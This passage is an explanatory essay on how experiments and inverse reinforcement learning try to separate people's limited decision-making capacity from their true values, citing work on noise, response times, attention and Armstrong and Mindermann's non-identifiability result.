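If people choose badly because they are short of time, their choices should settle as they get more time. If they value things differently, their choices should settle on options other than those the proposed standard recommends. Ortega and Stocker (2016) used this idea to estimate values and capacity separately in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*.

Thirty people attempted puzzles that required colouring three circles black or white so that they matched each of six surrounding patterns in at least one place. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, of which one was right. After 90 practice trials of ten seconds each, participants did 285 trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long they would have.

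In the model, the chance that a person gives answer y is proportional to

h(y) × e^(βU(y))

where h(y) is how often they give that answer out of habit, U(y) is how much they value it for the puzzle in front of them, and β measures the resources available. When β is 0 they follow habit, and as it grows they increasingly choose the answer they value most. Suppose someone has a favourite wrong answer that they give 30% of the time by habit, and gives each of the other seven 10% of the time. If the right answer has utility 1 and the rest have 0, their choices change as follows.

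| β | Right answer | Favourite wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% |
| 4 | 86% | 5% |

With a single time limit, no one could tell values from capacity, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every utility. Ortega and Stocker separated them by assuming that a person's utilities are the same at every time limit and only β changes. The model fitted the choices closely, but less well when they left out habit. The estimated β rose roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount to β. For the four puzzles people had practised, the answer with the highest estimated utility was correct.

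The method can make a lack of practice look like indifference, as it did with a fifth puzzle, which was the most common puzzle with its colours reversed. A right answer counted as much there as on the other puzzles, but participants hadn't practised this one and hadn't learned to find the answer in five seconds. Their estimated utilities for its answers were nearly flat, as if they hardly cared which one they gave. The method attributes errors to limited capacity only if they shrink over the range of times tested, and the rest end up in the estimated utilities. If Ruth still undervalued the Cardiff job after an hour's thought because she had never visited the city, the model would likewise treat her error as a dislike of Cardiff.

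### Raising the stakes

People may be able to choose well but not think the result is worth the effort. If so, larger rewards should remove their errors but not a real difference in values. Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested this in Nairobi with students who could earn more than a month's income for correct answers. The tasks were known to produce errors, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability, or letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. With the high stakes, participants spent about 40% longer on their answers, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

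These tasks had right answers and everyone wanted the money, so the remaining errors can't have come from differences in values. The experiment shows that limited capacity can cause a bias that persists even when the stakes are enormous. Raising the prize from £100 to £10,000 would not help most people factor 82,717 in ten seconds. If a bias shrinks when stakes rise, lack of effort was probably part of the cause, but if it persists, the person may lack the skill or may value things differently.

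Gambles pose a further problem because raising the stakes changes the options themselves. Someone can sensibly accept a bet over $10 and refuse the same bet over $10,000. Mirrors avoid this problem because a larger certain payment is better at any size. When Oprea multiplied the incentives by five, the fourfold pattern weakened in both lotteries and mirrors. The pattern also became only 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion became only 54% as strong. But he ran this version with university students and gave them more training, so the higher stakes may not have caused these changes.

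### Comparing people by ability

Experimenters can compare people who differ in intelligence, which is easier than making someone more intelligent. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West argued in a series of papers around 2000 that such comparisons help settle disputes over which answer is rational. If people depart from a standard because the computation is too hard, those with more cognitive ability should depart from it less. But if both answers are equally reasonable and people merely differ in taste, ability should make no difference.

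Students with higher scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, gave the textbook answer more often on many reasoning problems. But on certain problems about combining evidence with background frequencies, they gave it no more often than lower scorers, or less often. The researchers took this as a reason to question whether the textbook answer was right in those cases.

The argument is somewhat persuasive where experts disagree and nobody has a better test. But high scores can correlate with an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. High scorers may have taken a statistics course and learned what the examiner wants. They may also be richer on average, and losing $10 matters less to someone with more money, so they could accept more small bets without reasoning any better.

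Carelessness is another possible explanation. Oprea found that people who scored low on a short test of reflective thinking showed the classic patterns more strongly, in both mirrors and lotteries. Simonsohn replies on Data Colada that this would happen if low scorers picked numbers at random more often. Suppose 5% of high scorers and 25% of low scorers do so, and everyone else values 10 boxes of $25 at $2.50. The average valuation will be $3 among high scorers and $5 among low scorers, even though the attentive people in both groups have identical values.

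### Explaining the rule and asking again

Of these methods, asking people to reconsider their choices most directly tests the definition of a capacity limit. Someone who broke a rule by oversight should want to correct the choice once they understand the rule, while someone who values things differently should stand by it.

The obvious case is the pair of choices that Allais put to Savage. In the version with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500, if each 1% chance is a numbered ticket, the two choices differ only in 66 tickets. These pay $2,400 under both options in the first choice and nothing under both in the second. By Savage's sure-thing principle, people should ignore tickets that pay the same under both options, so anyone who takes the safer option in the first choice should also take it in the second. Allais's defenders can answer that the 66 tickets matter because they help to make $2,400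 certain in the first choice, and someone who gave that up and won nothing would feel much worse about it.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for both positions and let them choose again. Most of those who had broken Savage's rule broke it again. By the definitions used here, that suggests a different valuation, at least among people who understood the argument for the rule. But some may not have understood it, and others may have kept their first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent.

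Participants may also defer to the experimenter. In an earlier study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, business executives mostly came to accept the axioms, but they had discussed their choices with the researcher, who could have influenced them. Slovic and Tversky reduced this pressure by presenting the arguments on both sides in writing.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) reversed the order by first asking people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, with money depending on the answer. People then chose between lotteries, and when a choice broke a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choice, withdraw the rule or leave the conflict alone. Many people endorsed the standard rules and revised their choices to fit them. Few endorsed rules that required the opposite of the standard ones, so participants weren't just agreeing with every rule they were shown.

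This design reduces deference but can't remove it, because pointing out a conflict suggests that something needs fixing. An abstract rule can also sound more attractive than its consequences. Someone may endorse "ignore tickets that make no difference" without thinking of a case in which they would regret losing a certain $2,400. Letting people withdraw the rule helps, since they can decide that the rule was the mistake. The results differ from Slovic and Tversky's partly because their experiment tested whether an argument could change people's minds about a particular choice, while this one tested whether people would keep to rules they had already accepted.

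Bernheim and colleagues point out a limit to what such tests can prove. Suppose someone drinks a lot of sugary drinks. An observer can show that the person doesn't know the health risks, or hasn't thought about them. But if the person knows all the consequences and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no fact can prove the judgement wrong.

### Asking people how sure they are

A simpler approach is to ask people whether they trust their own choices. Enke and Graeber (2023) did this in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, their term for a person's doubt that an answer is best by their own standards. People who reported more of this doubt responded less to changes in the probability of winning, so their valuations of likely and unlikely prizes were closer together. Making the gambles more complicated increased both the doubt and this compression of valuations. If the fourfold pattern expressed confident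 tastes, doubt shouldn't predict it so well. Oprea found that people who thought they had probably chosen badly also showed the classic patterns more strongly, including in mirrors.

But low confidence can mean several things. In the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. In the 11% of risky choices with ratings below 50, people took the safer option only 43% of the time, compared with 78% in the rest. The common ratio effect also reversed. If low confidence marks mistakes, people took risks by mistake and their considered preference was for caution. The mirrors in the same experiment seemed to show the opposite.

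Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants to rate eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. Four implied that the person might have chosen badly, such as not understanding the options or using a shortcut. The other four, such as being nearly indifferent or having picked a gamble that might not pay off, didn't imply this. For risky choices, a reason that implied a possible mistake got the top rating 22% of the time, and one of the other reasons did 87% of the time (ties make the total exceed 100%). The riskiness of the chosen option was the top reason in half of all cases. For riskless choices, a reason that implied a possible mistake got the top rating 52% of the time.

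A repeat of the experiment used a question from Enke and colleagues that asks how certain people are that a choice is "actually your best decision". The share of risky choices for which people gave top ratings to reasons that implied a mistake rose to 38%, but the share for the other reasons was still 81%. So a person who says "I'm only 60% sure about this gamble" usually means that the gamble might lose.

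This doesn't refute Enke and Graeber's finding that doubt predicts weaker responses to probability, as Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge. But in their data, people with low confidence responded more strongly to changes in the options when choices were risky, and less strongly only when choices were riskless. High confidence doesn't guarantee that a choice is free of mistakes either, since people often hold misconceptions with great confidence.

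The table sets the tests side by side.

| Test | If capacity is the cause | If values are the cause | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the risk | The pattern remains | The pattern disappears | People mistake the mirror for a lottery, answer at random or distrust their own sums |
| Allow more time | Choices move towards the standard | Choices settle somewhere else | Missing knowledge looks like a lack of interest |
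| Raise the stakes | Errors shrink if effort was the shortage | The pattern remains | Effort can't replace skill, and larger gambles are different options |
| Compare people by ability | More able people depart less | Ability makes no difference | Ability goes with schooling, wealth and attention |
| Explain the rule and ask again | People correct their choices | People stand by them | People defer to the experimenter, cling to first answers or miss the argument |
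| Ask about confidence | Departures go with doubt | Doubt makes no difference | People report the riskiness of the option instead of doubt about their choice |

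## Can choices alone show which it is?

Economists infer people's utilities from records of their purchases, journeys or job moves. Computer scientists do the same and call it inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike an experimenter, someone who has only these records can't remove the risk from a choice, allow more time or explain a rule. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both fields presume that the people they observe are rational experts. If people have limits, the observer must use the same record to infer both what they value and how they turn those values into choices.

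### Five explanations of two choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns values into choices, including a person's skills, habits and biases. They write R for the person's values, p for the planner and π for what the person does in every possible situation. A planner and a set of values fit the behaviour if

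p(R) = π

Suppose Ruth chooses a job in Leeds over one in Cardiff when she is offered both in the morning, but chooses Cardiff when she gets the same offers late at night. If those two choices are all we know about her behaviour, at least five explanations fit.

| What Ruth values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Leeds more than Cardiff | Takes the better job when rested and the worse one when tired |
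| Cardiff more than Leeds | Takes the worse job when rested and the better one when tired |
| Leeds in the morning, Cardiff at night | Always takes what she values most |
| Cardiff in the morning, Leeds at night | Always takes what she values least |
| Nothing | Takes Leeds in the morning and Cardiff at night out of habit |

Most people would say that she prefers Leeds and chooses badly when tired, because tiredness limits her capacity. But she may value different jobs at different hours, in which case her night-time choice is no mistake. The two choices don't favour either explanation.

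The general proof is short. Take any behaviour π and any values R, and let p be the planner that ignores the values it receives and always produces π. Then p(R) = π, so every set of values fits every behaviour. Watching Ruth for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. This ambiguity matters much more than the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale, which never affect a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever an observer does on the person's behalf, some set of values makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

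### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and a set of values by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both. Running the planner on the values produces the behaviour, so adding a few symbols to this program turns it into a program that writes out the behaviour. The program for a pair that fits the behaviour therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.

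But adding a few symbols to a description of someone's behaviour is also enough to turn it into an explanation in which she acts from habit and has no values. Adding a few more makes her a perfect maximizer, who gets 1 for each action she in fact takes and 0 for any other, or a perfect minimizer of the opposite values. These three explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

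The explanation we want also has to separate mistakes from values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the influence seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how much of the price people will pay for each good is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of the argument a conjecture, and their evidence is that people disagree about what is irrational and nobody has found a simple rule for it.

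The conjecture could be wrong. If Ruth's values and limits do produce her behaviour, the shortest description of that behaviour may contain them as separate parts. The intended explanation would then be about as short as the others, so we still couldn't use simplicity to choose it over them.

Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite either. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few symbols, and which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language. Those few symbols can matter, because the usual way of turning program lengths into probabilities halves the probability with each extra bit, so ten extra bits make an explanation about 1,000 times less probable.

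### What else is known about people

In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Calling fits both aims, even though they are opposites. Someone who could follow her reasoning would see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner. They could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand.

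Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such observations would settle the question in practice, but reply that the observer is already assuming a great deal about how people work. The same reply applies to what people say, because talking is behaviour. A complete description of what Ruth does includes her saying the next morning that she was too tired to think. A Ruth who really preferred Cardiff would say the same, given a suitable planner.

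The reply is correct, but it shows only that the observer needs some assumption. It isn't evidence against ordinary assumptions, such as that people usually mean what they say, or that they choose better by their own standards when rested than when exhausted. The definition of a capacity limit used here already assumes that what people would choose after relief from a shortage is better evidence of their values than what they choose during it.

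People also routinely infer each other's beliefs, goals and desires, as Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. People often agree in these judgements, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that they share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Such assumptions easily rule out the possibility that Ruth values nothing or always takes the job she values least. They are less useful for deciding whether her night-time choice was a mistake or a real change in what she wanted, because people disagree about cases like that.

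### Thousands of explanations for one person

Economists usually consider a much narrower range of planners. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) counted how many explanations remain, using an experiment by Paola Manzini in which 277 members of a knitting website chose from every possible menu of two to four dresses. The choices of 195 people fitted a single ranking. For the other 82, Akgün and Gerasimou tried a theory of limited attention, in which a person has a fixed ranking but overlooks some options, and removing an overlooked option doesn't change what else she notices.

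The theory fitted 75 of the 82 perfectly, but on average with 1,932 different combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention. Many of these differed only in how much the person overlooked. When Akgün and Gerasimou kept only the combinations in which the person noticed as much as possible for a given ranking, about eight remained.

In a second experiment with five ponchos, the theory fitted all 167 people whose choices didn't fit a single ranking, and it fitted one of them in nearly 351,000 ways. It also fitted all 10,000 simulated people who chose at random, so the perfect fit isn't evidence that anyone overlooked anything. The theory could fit so many patterns of choice partly because nobody had chosen from menus of three ponchos. When Akgün and Gerasimou instead looked for the ranking that required the fewest mistakes, they usually found just one. A single ranking is easier to use,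 but this method assumes that the choices that don't fit it were mistakes.

Different assumptions about what people overlook can lead to different conclusions about which option they like best. Suppose Ruth chooses a job in Leeds over one in Cardiff, Cardiff over Hull, and Hull over Leeds, and chooses Leeds when all three are available. She may rank Leeds first, Cardiff second and Hull last, but overlook Leeds when the only alternative is Hull, and overlook Hull when all three are available. This fits the theory above. In another theory that Akgün and Gerasimou tested, long menus overwhelm people, so anything they notice in a long menu they still notice when other options are removed. Under that theory, Ruth could rank Cardiff first, Hull second and Leeds last, if she overlooks Cardiff whenever Leeds is available and notices only Leeds when she has all three.

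### What slow choices reveal

Someone's choices can be misleading even if they always take what seems better at the moment. Let v be how much better Leeds seems to Ruth than Cardiff at a given moment. If she takes Leeds 60% of the time, v is usually positive. But its average could still be negative, because the negative values might be much further from zero.

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show that without assumptions about the noise, choices reveal nothing about which option has the higher average utility. In one of their examples, a person chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-20 chance of 20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the certain payment 60% of the time. But when they prefer the gamble, they prefer it by a larger margin, so its average utility is 0.05 higher.

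Response times can help because people decide faster when two options are further apart in value. They even take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close. A quick choice of Cardiff therefore suggests that it seemed much better at that moment, while a slow one suggests that it was only just ahead. Let p be the share of occasions on which Ruth takes Leeds, and let F_L(t) and F_C(t) be the shares of her Leeds and Cardiff choices that she makes within time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that Leeds has at least as high an average utility if

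p × F_L(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_C(t) for every t

In other words, Ruth has chosen Leeds at least as often as Cardiff within every time limit the observer might pick. The table gives two invented records of 100 choices.

| Choices made within | Slow to take Cardiff | Quick to take Cardiff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Leeds 12, Cardiff 4 | Leeds 5, Cardiff 20 |
| 5 seconds | Leeds 35, Cardiff 20 | Leeds 30, Cardiff 34 |
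| Any time | Leeds 60, Cardiff 40 | Leeds 60, Cardiff 40 |

If Leeds is also ahead at every time in between, the middle column shows that Ruth prefers it on average. The last column doesn't show which job she prefers, although the totals are the same.

To see why the condition works, note that a choice within a given time means that the jobs differed by at least some amount d. The condition therefore says that for every d, v is above d at least as often as it is below −d. The average of v is

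E[v] = ∫₀^∞ [P(v > d) − P(v < −d)] dd

so it can't be negative. The observer doesn't need to know how quickly Ruth decides at each value of v, only that larger differences make her faster.

If we also assume that the noise is symmetric, response times can predict comparisons that a person hasn't been asked to make. If Ruth takes Leeds over Cardiff slowly but Leeds over Hull quickly, Cardiff is probably closer to Leeds in value, so she should prefer Cardiff to Hull. For each pair, the observer takes the response times from the trials where she chose Leeds and finds the time below which a share (1 − p)/p of them fall, where p is the share of trials in which she chose Leeds. The observer compares these percentiles rather than averages or medians. If Leeds beats Cardiff 60% of the time, the percentile is the 67th, and if it beats Hull 80% of the time, the 25th. With symmetric noise, v is more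 than twice its average as often as it is below zero, so this percentile is the time she takes when v is exactly twice its average.

The method removes the ambiguity that noise causes, but it treats the average of v as the person's preference, so it can't detect a lasting mistake. Quick impulses can also break the link between speed and value, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge. Response times still seem worth collecting. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) found that they affected estimates of economically important quantities in an application to choices between earlier and later payments.

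### Assuming a particular limit

An observer who assumes a particular kind of mental limit can sometimes infer values from choices alone. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, considers consumers who all value a product equally but notice it only when its price is below a personal threshold. Suppose 70 of 100 people buy a gym membership at £40, 50 buy it at £60, and sales continue until the price reaches £100. If everyone has the same preferences and somebody paid almost £100, the membership must be worth at least about £100 to everyone.

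Now suppose the price rises from £40 to £60. In both theories, the 50 people who still buy lose £20 each. In the standard theory, the 20 who stop buying value the membership at between £40 and £60, so they lose about £10 each on average. In Patel's theory, the membership is worth at least £100 to them and they stop buying because they no longer notice it, so they each lose the gain of at least £60 they made at the old price. The total loss is about £1,200 in the standard theory and at least £2,200 in Patel's, although the sales are identical.

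Patel proves that the attention theory can reproduce any sales record that a common version of the standard theory can, and that it always implies losses at least as large. But the attention theory's estimate depends on assuming that people's values don't differ. The opposite assumption can work just as well. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examined pooled choices that no single scale of values could explain. Difficulty comparing options may produce such patterns, but differences between people's preferences were enough to explain them well in both cases it tested.

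An observer can also list several possible limits and infer which ones a person has together with the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman that does this for short-sighted planning and for giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Suppose Ruth values a café lunch at 10 and a pastry at 6, and divides each value by one plus the number of minutes she must wait. The café is two minutes past the bakery. Ten minutes before reaching the bakery, she values the lunch at 10/13 = 0.77 and the pastry at 6/11 = 0.55, so she sets off for the café. At the bakery door, she values the pastry at 6 and the lunch at 10/3 = 3.3, so she buys the pastry.

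If she buys twenty pastries in a row, an observer who allows only for random errors will conclude that she prefers pastries. An observer who allows for impatience can conclude that she values the lunch more, but only by assuming that impatience is a flaw in the planner and not something she values.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that people run a known procedure but stop it early. They infer both each person's goals and how long the person calculated. Their method predicts that a chess player who looks two moves ahead will miss a three-move trap but will rarely make a mistake that can be punished in one move. It predicted routes, remarks and chess moves as well as or better than models that treat mistakes as random noise. The inferred amounts of calculation also correlated with the chess players' skill, which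 suggests that they measured something real. In chess, though, the observer already knows that both players want to win.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the limit on foresight vary from moment to moment. From the actions of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway, they inferred both what these people valued and how far ahead they planned in each situation. Their method correctly predicted 65% of actions in the road crossing and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

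The inferred values changed much less. They correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway, nearly as closely as repeated runs of the new method correlated with each other (about 0.80 and 0.87). This may mean that values are easy to recover even when a method assumes the wrong limits. But nobody knows what the participants valued, so both methods could be wrong in the same way.

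### When the assumed limit is wrong

The noise model of Khaw and colleagues shows how an error about limits becomes an error about values. In the earlier example, β (the share of a difference that survives the noise) was 0.8, and someone with linear utility wanted a 58% chance of $19.76 in place of a certain $10. Suppose instead that the utility of x dollars is x^a. The gamble then seems as good as the certain payment when the ratio of the prize to the certain payment is

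(1/p)^(1/(aβ))

where p is now the chance of winning. Only the product of a and β appears in this formula, so the person's typical threshold can't separate them. An observer who assumes a value of β will infer a value of a to match.

| Assumed β | Inferred a | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Dislikes risk |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | Dislikes risk slightly |
| 0.8 | 1 | Is indifferent to risk |
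| 0.7 | 1.14 | Likes risk |

Every row fits the threshold perfectly. An observer who assumes the person calculates exactly would advise them to take $10 over a 58% chance of $19. But that gamble is worth $11.02 on average, and the person would prefer it by their own standards. The inconsistency of the person's choices would help the observer estimate the noise, but β also depends on the range of amounts the person expected to see, which the observer still has to assume.

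In this example, a small error about β causes only a small error about values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that this isn't true in general. For any record of choices from a continuous range of actions, the paper constructs a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes in every situation, but whose values the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's tendencies at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

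They also prove a more hopeful result for people whose choices respond to their values in a regular way. Roughly, making chocolate more valuable to someone who already prefers it to vanilla should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in values ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, and c is larger when the probabilities depend more sharply on values. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2. Dividing D by four halves this limit. If c is only 0.01, the limit is 2, which may be too large to be useful. In tests with simulated biases and with data from real people, Hong and colleagues found that small errors about limits did not lead to large errors about values.

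Their result assumes that the correct model of the person's limits would identify the person's values uniquely. It therefore doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because an observer can't tell from a good fit that the assumed limits are nearly right. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who may fail to notice patches of ice when there are traffic cones nearby. An observer who assumes unlimited attention could still explain why they drive over the ice by supposing that they enjoy it, especially between cones.

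People's limits can also change while someone is observing their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for inferring values from imperfect choices assume that behaviour stays the same, which isn't true of anyone still learning.

### Measuring the distance from expected utility

An observer might avoid these assumptions by measuring only how far someone's choices are from expected utility theory. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, do this for people who divide a budget between payments that depend on chance. If a person is averse to risk and maximizes expected utility, a purchase that includes some of each payment satisfies

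[P(heads) × u′(h)] / [P(tails) × u′(t)] = price of heads / price of tails

where h and t are the amounts the person will receive after heads and after tails, and u′ is the extra utility from one more pound.

Suppose Ruth can buy payments that depend on the toss of a fair coin. Each pound she would receive after heads costs 55p, and each pound after tails costs 50p. She spends £100 on £100 after heads and £90 after tails, so she buys more of the more expensive payment. Under expected utility theory, the value to her of an extra pound when she has £100, divided by its value when she has £90, should equal the ratio of the prices, which is 1.1. But an extra pound is worth no more to her when she has £100 than when she has £90, so the first ratio is at most 1. Her choice is therefore 10% away from expected utility theory.

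Echenique and colleagues show that three kinds of adjustment give the same distance, which is 10% for Ruth. She may have misread the prices as equal. She may have believed that heads was 1.1 times as likely as tails, which is a probability of 52.4%. Or a pound may have been worth 10% more to her after heads, perhaps because she had promised to treat a friend if the coin landed that way. The distance therefore can't distinguish a capacity limit, such as misreading a price, from a different valuation, such as wanting money more after heads.

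The measure is still useful for finding people whose choices need explaining. Echenique and colleagues applied it to three experiments, each with more than 1,000 people. Many participants chose consistently enough to be maximizing some utility function, but not expected utility. Participants who were younger, had higher cognitive ability or were working made choices closer to expected utility theory. This fits the idea that limited capacity causes some of the deviation from the theory, but comparing people by ability has the same weaknesses here as in other experiments.

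### Predicting choices without explaining them

Accurate predictions don't reveal the cause either. Ho and Griffiths describe a study of choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. With enough data, a neural network with no built-in theory predicted people's choices better than every existing psychological theory, but a mixture of classic theories then predicted them equally well. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a program that copied people's actions without inferring any values predicted 69% of actions on the road and 79% on the highway, better than the methods that inferred values.

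Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, gives a more striking example of successful prediction. In the data, 1,000 American adults made choices about risk, delayed payments, losses and sharing money with others. Each task was a list of choices like the ones in Oprea's experiment, and the answer was the row where the person switched from one option to the other. Aguiar hid all of a person's choices of one kind and had a general-purpose prediction program estimate them from the person's other choices and other people's answers. The average error was 17% smaller than from predicting the typical answer for everyone. The improvement disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the visible choices between people, so it must have come from consistent patterns within each person's choices.

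Aguiar then replaced the last stage of the program with a single utility function for all the tasks. The new version came within two rows of the person's answer 66% of the time, compared with 71% for the original program and 40% for the typical answer. When Aguiar fitted the utility function without using any answers of the hidden kind, the figure was still 63%.

This is good evidence that people's choices about risk, time and money have something in common. But the utility function gives the highest value to the answer closest to the one the program predicts for that person. If someone regularly gave up a guaranteed $22.50 for $18, as many of Oprea's participants did, a function of this kind would rank that answer highest. The person would then count as a perfect maximizer who values whatever they do, which is one of the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann showed will always fit.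 Aguiar claims only that the function ranks the answers available in these tasks, and notes that using it to judge which new options are better for people would require further assumptions.
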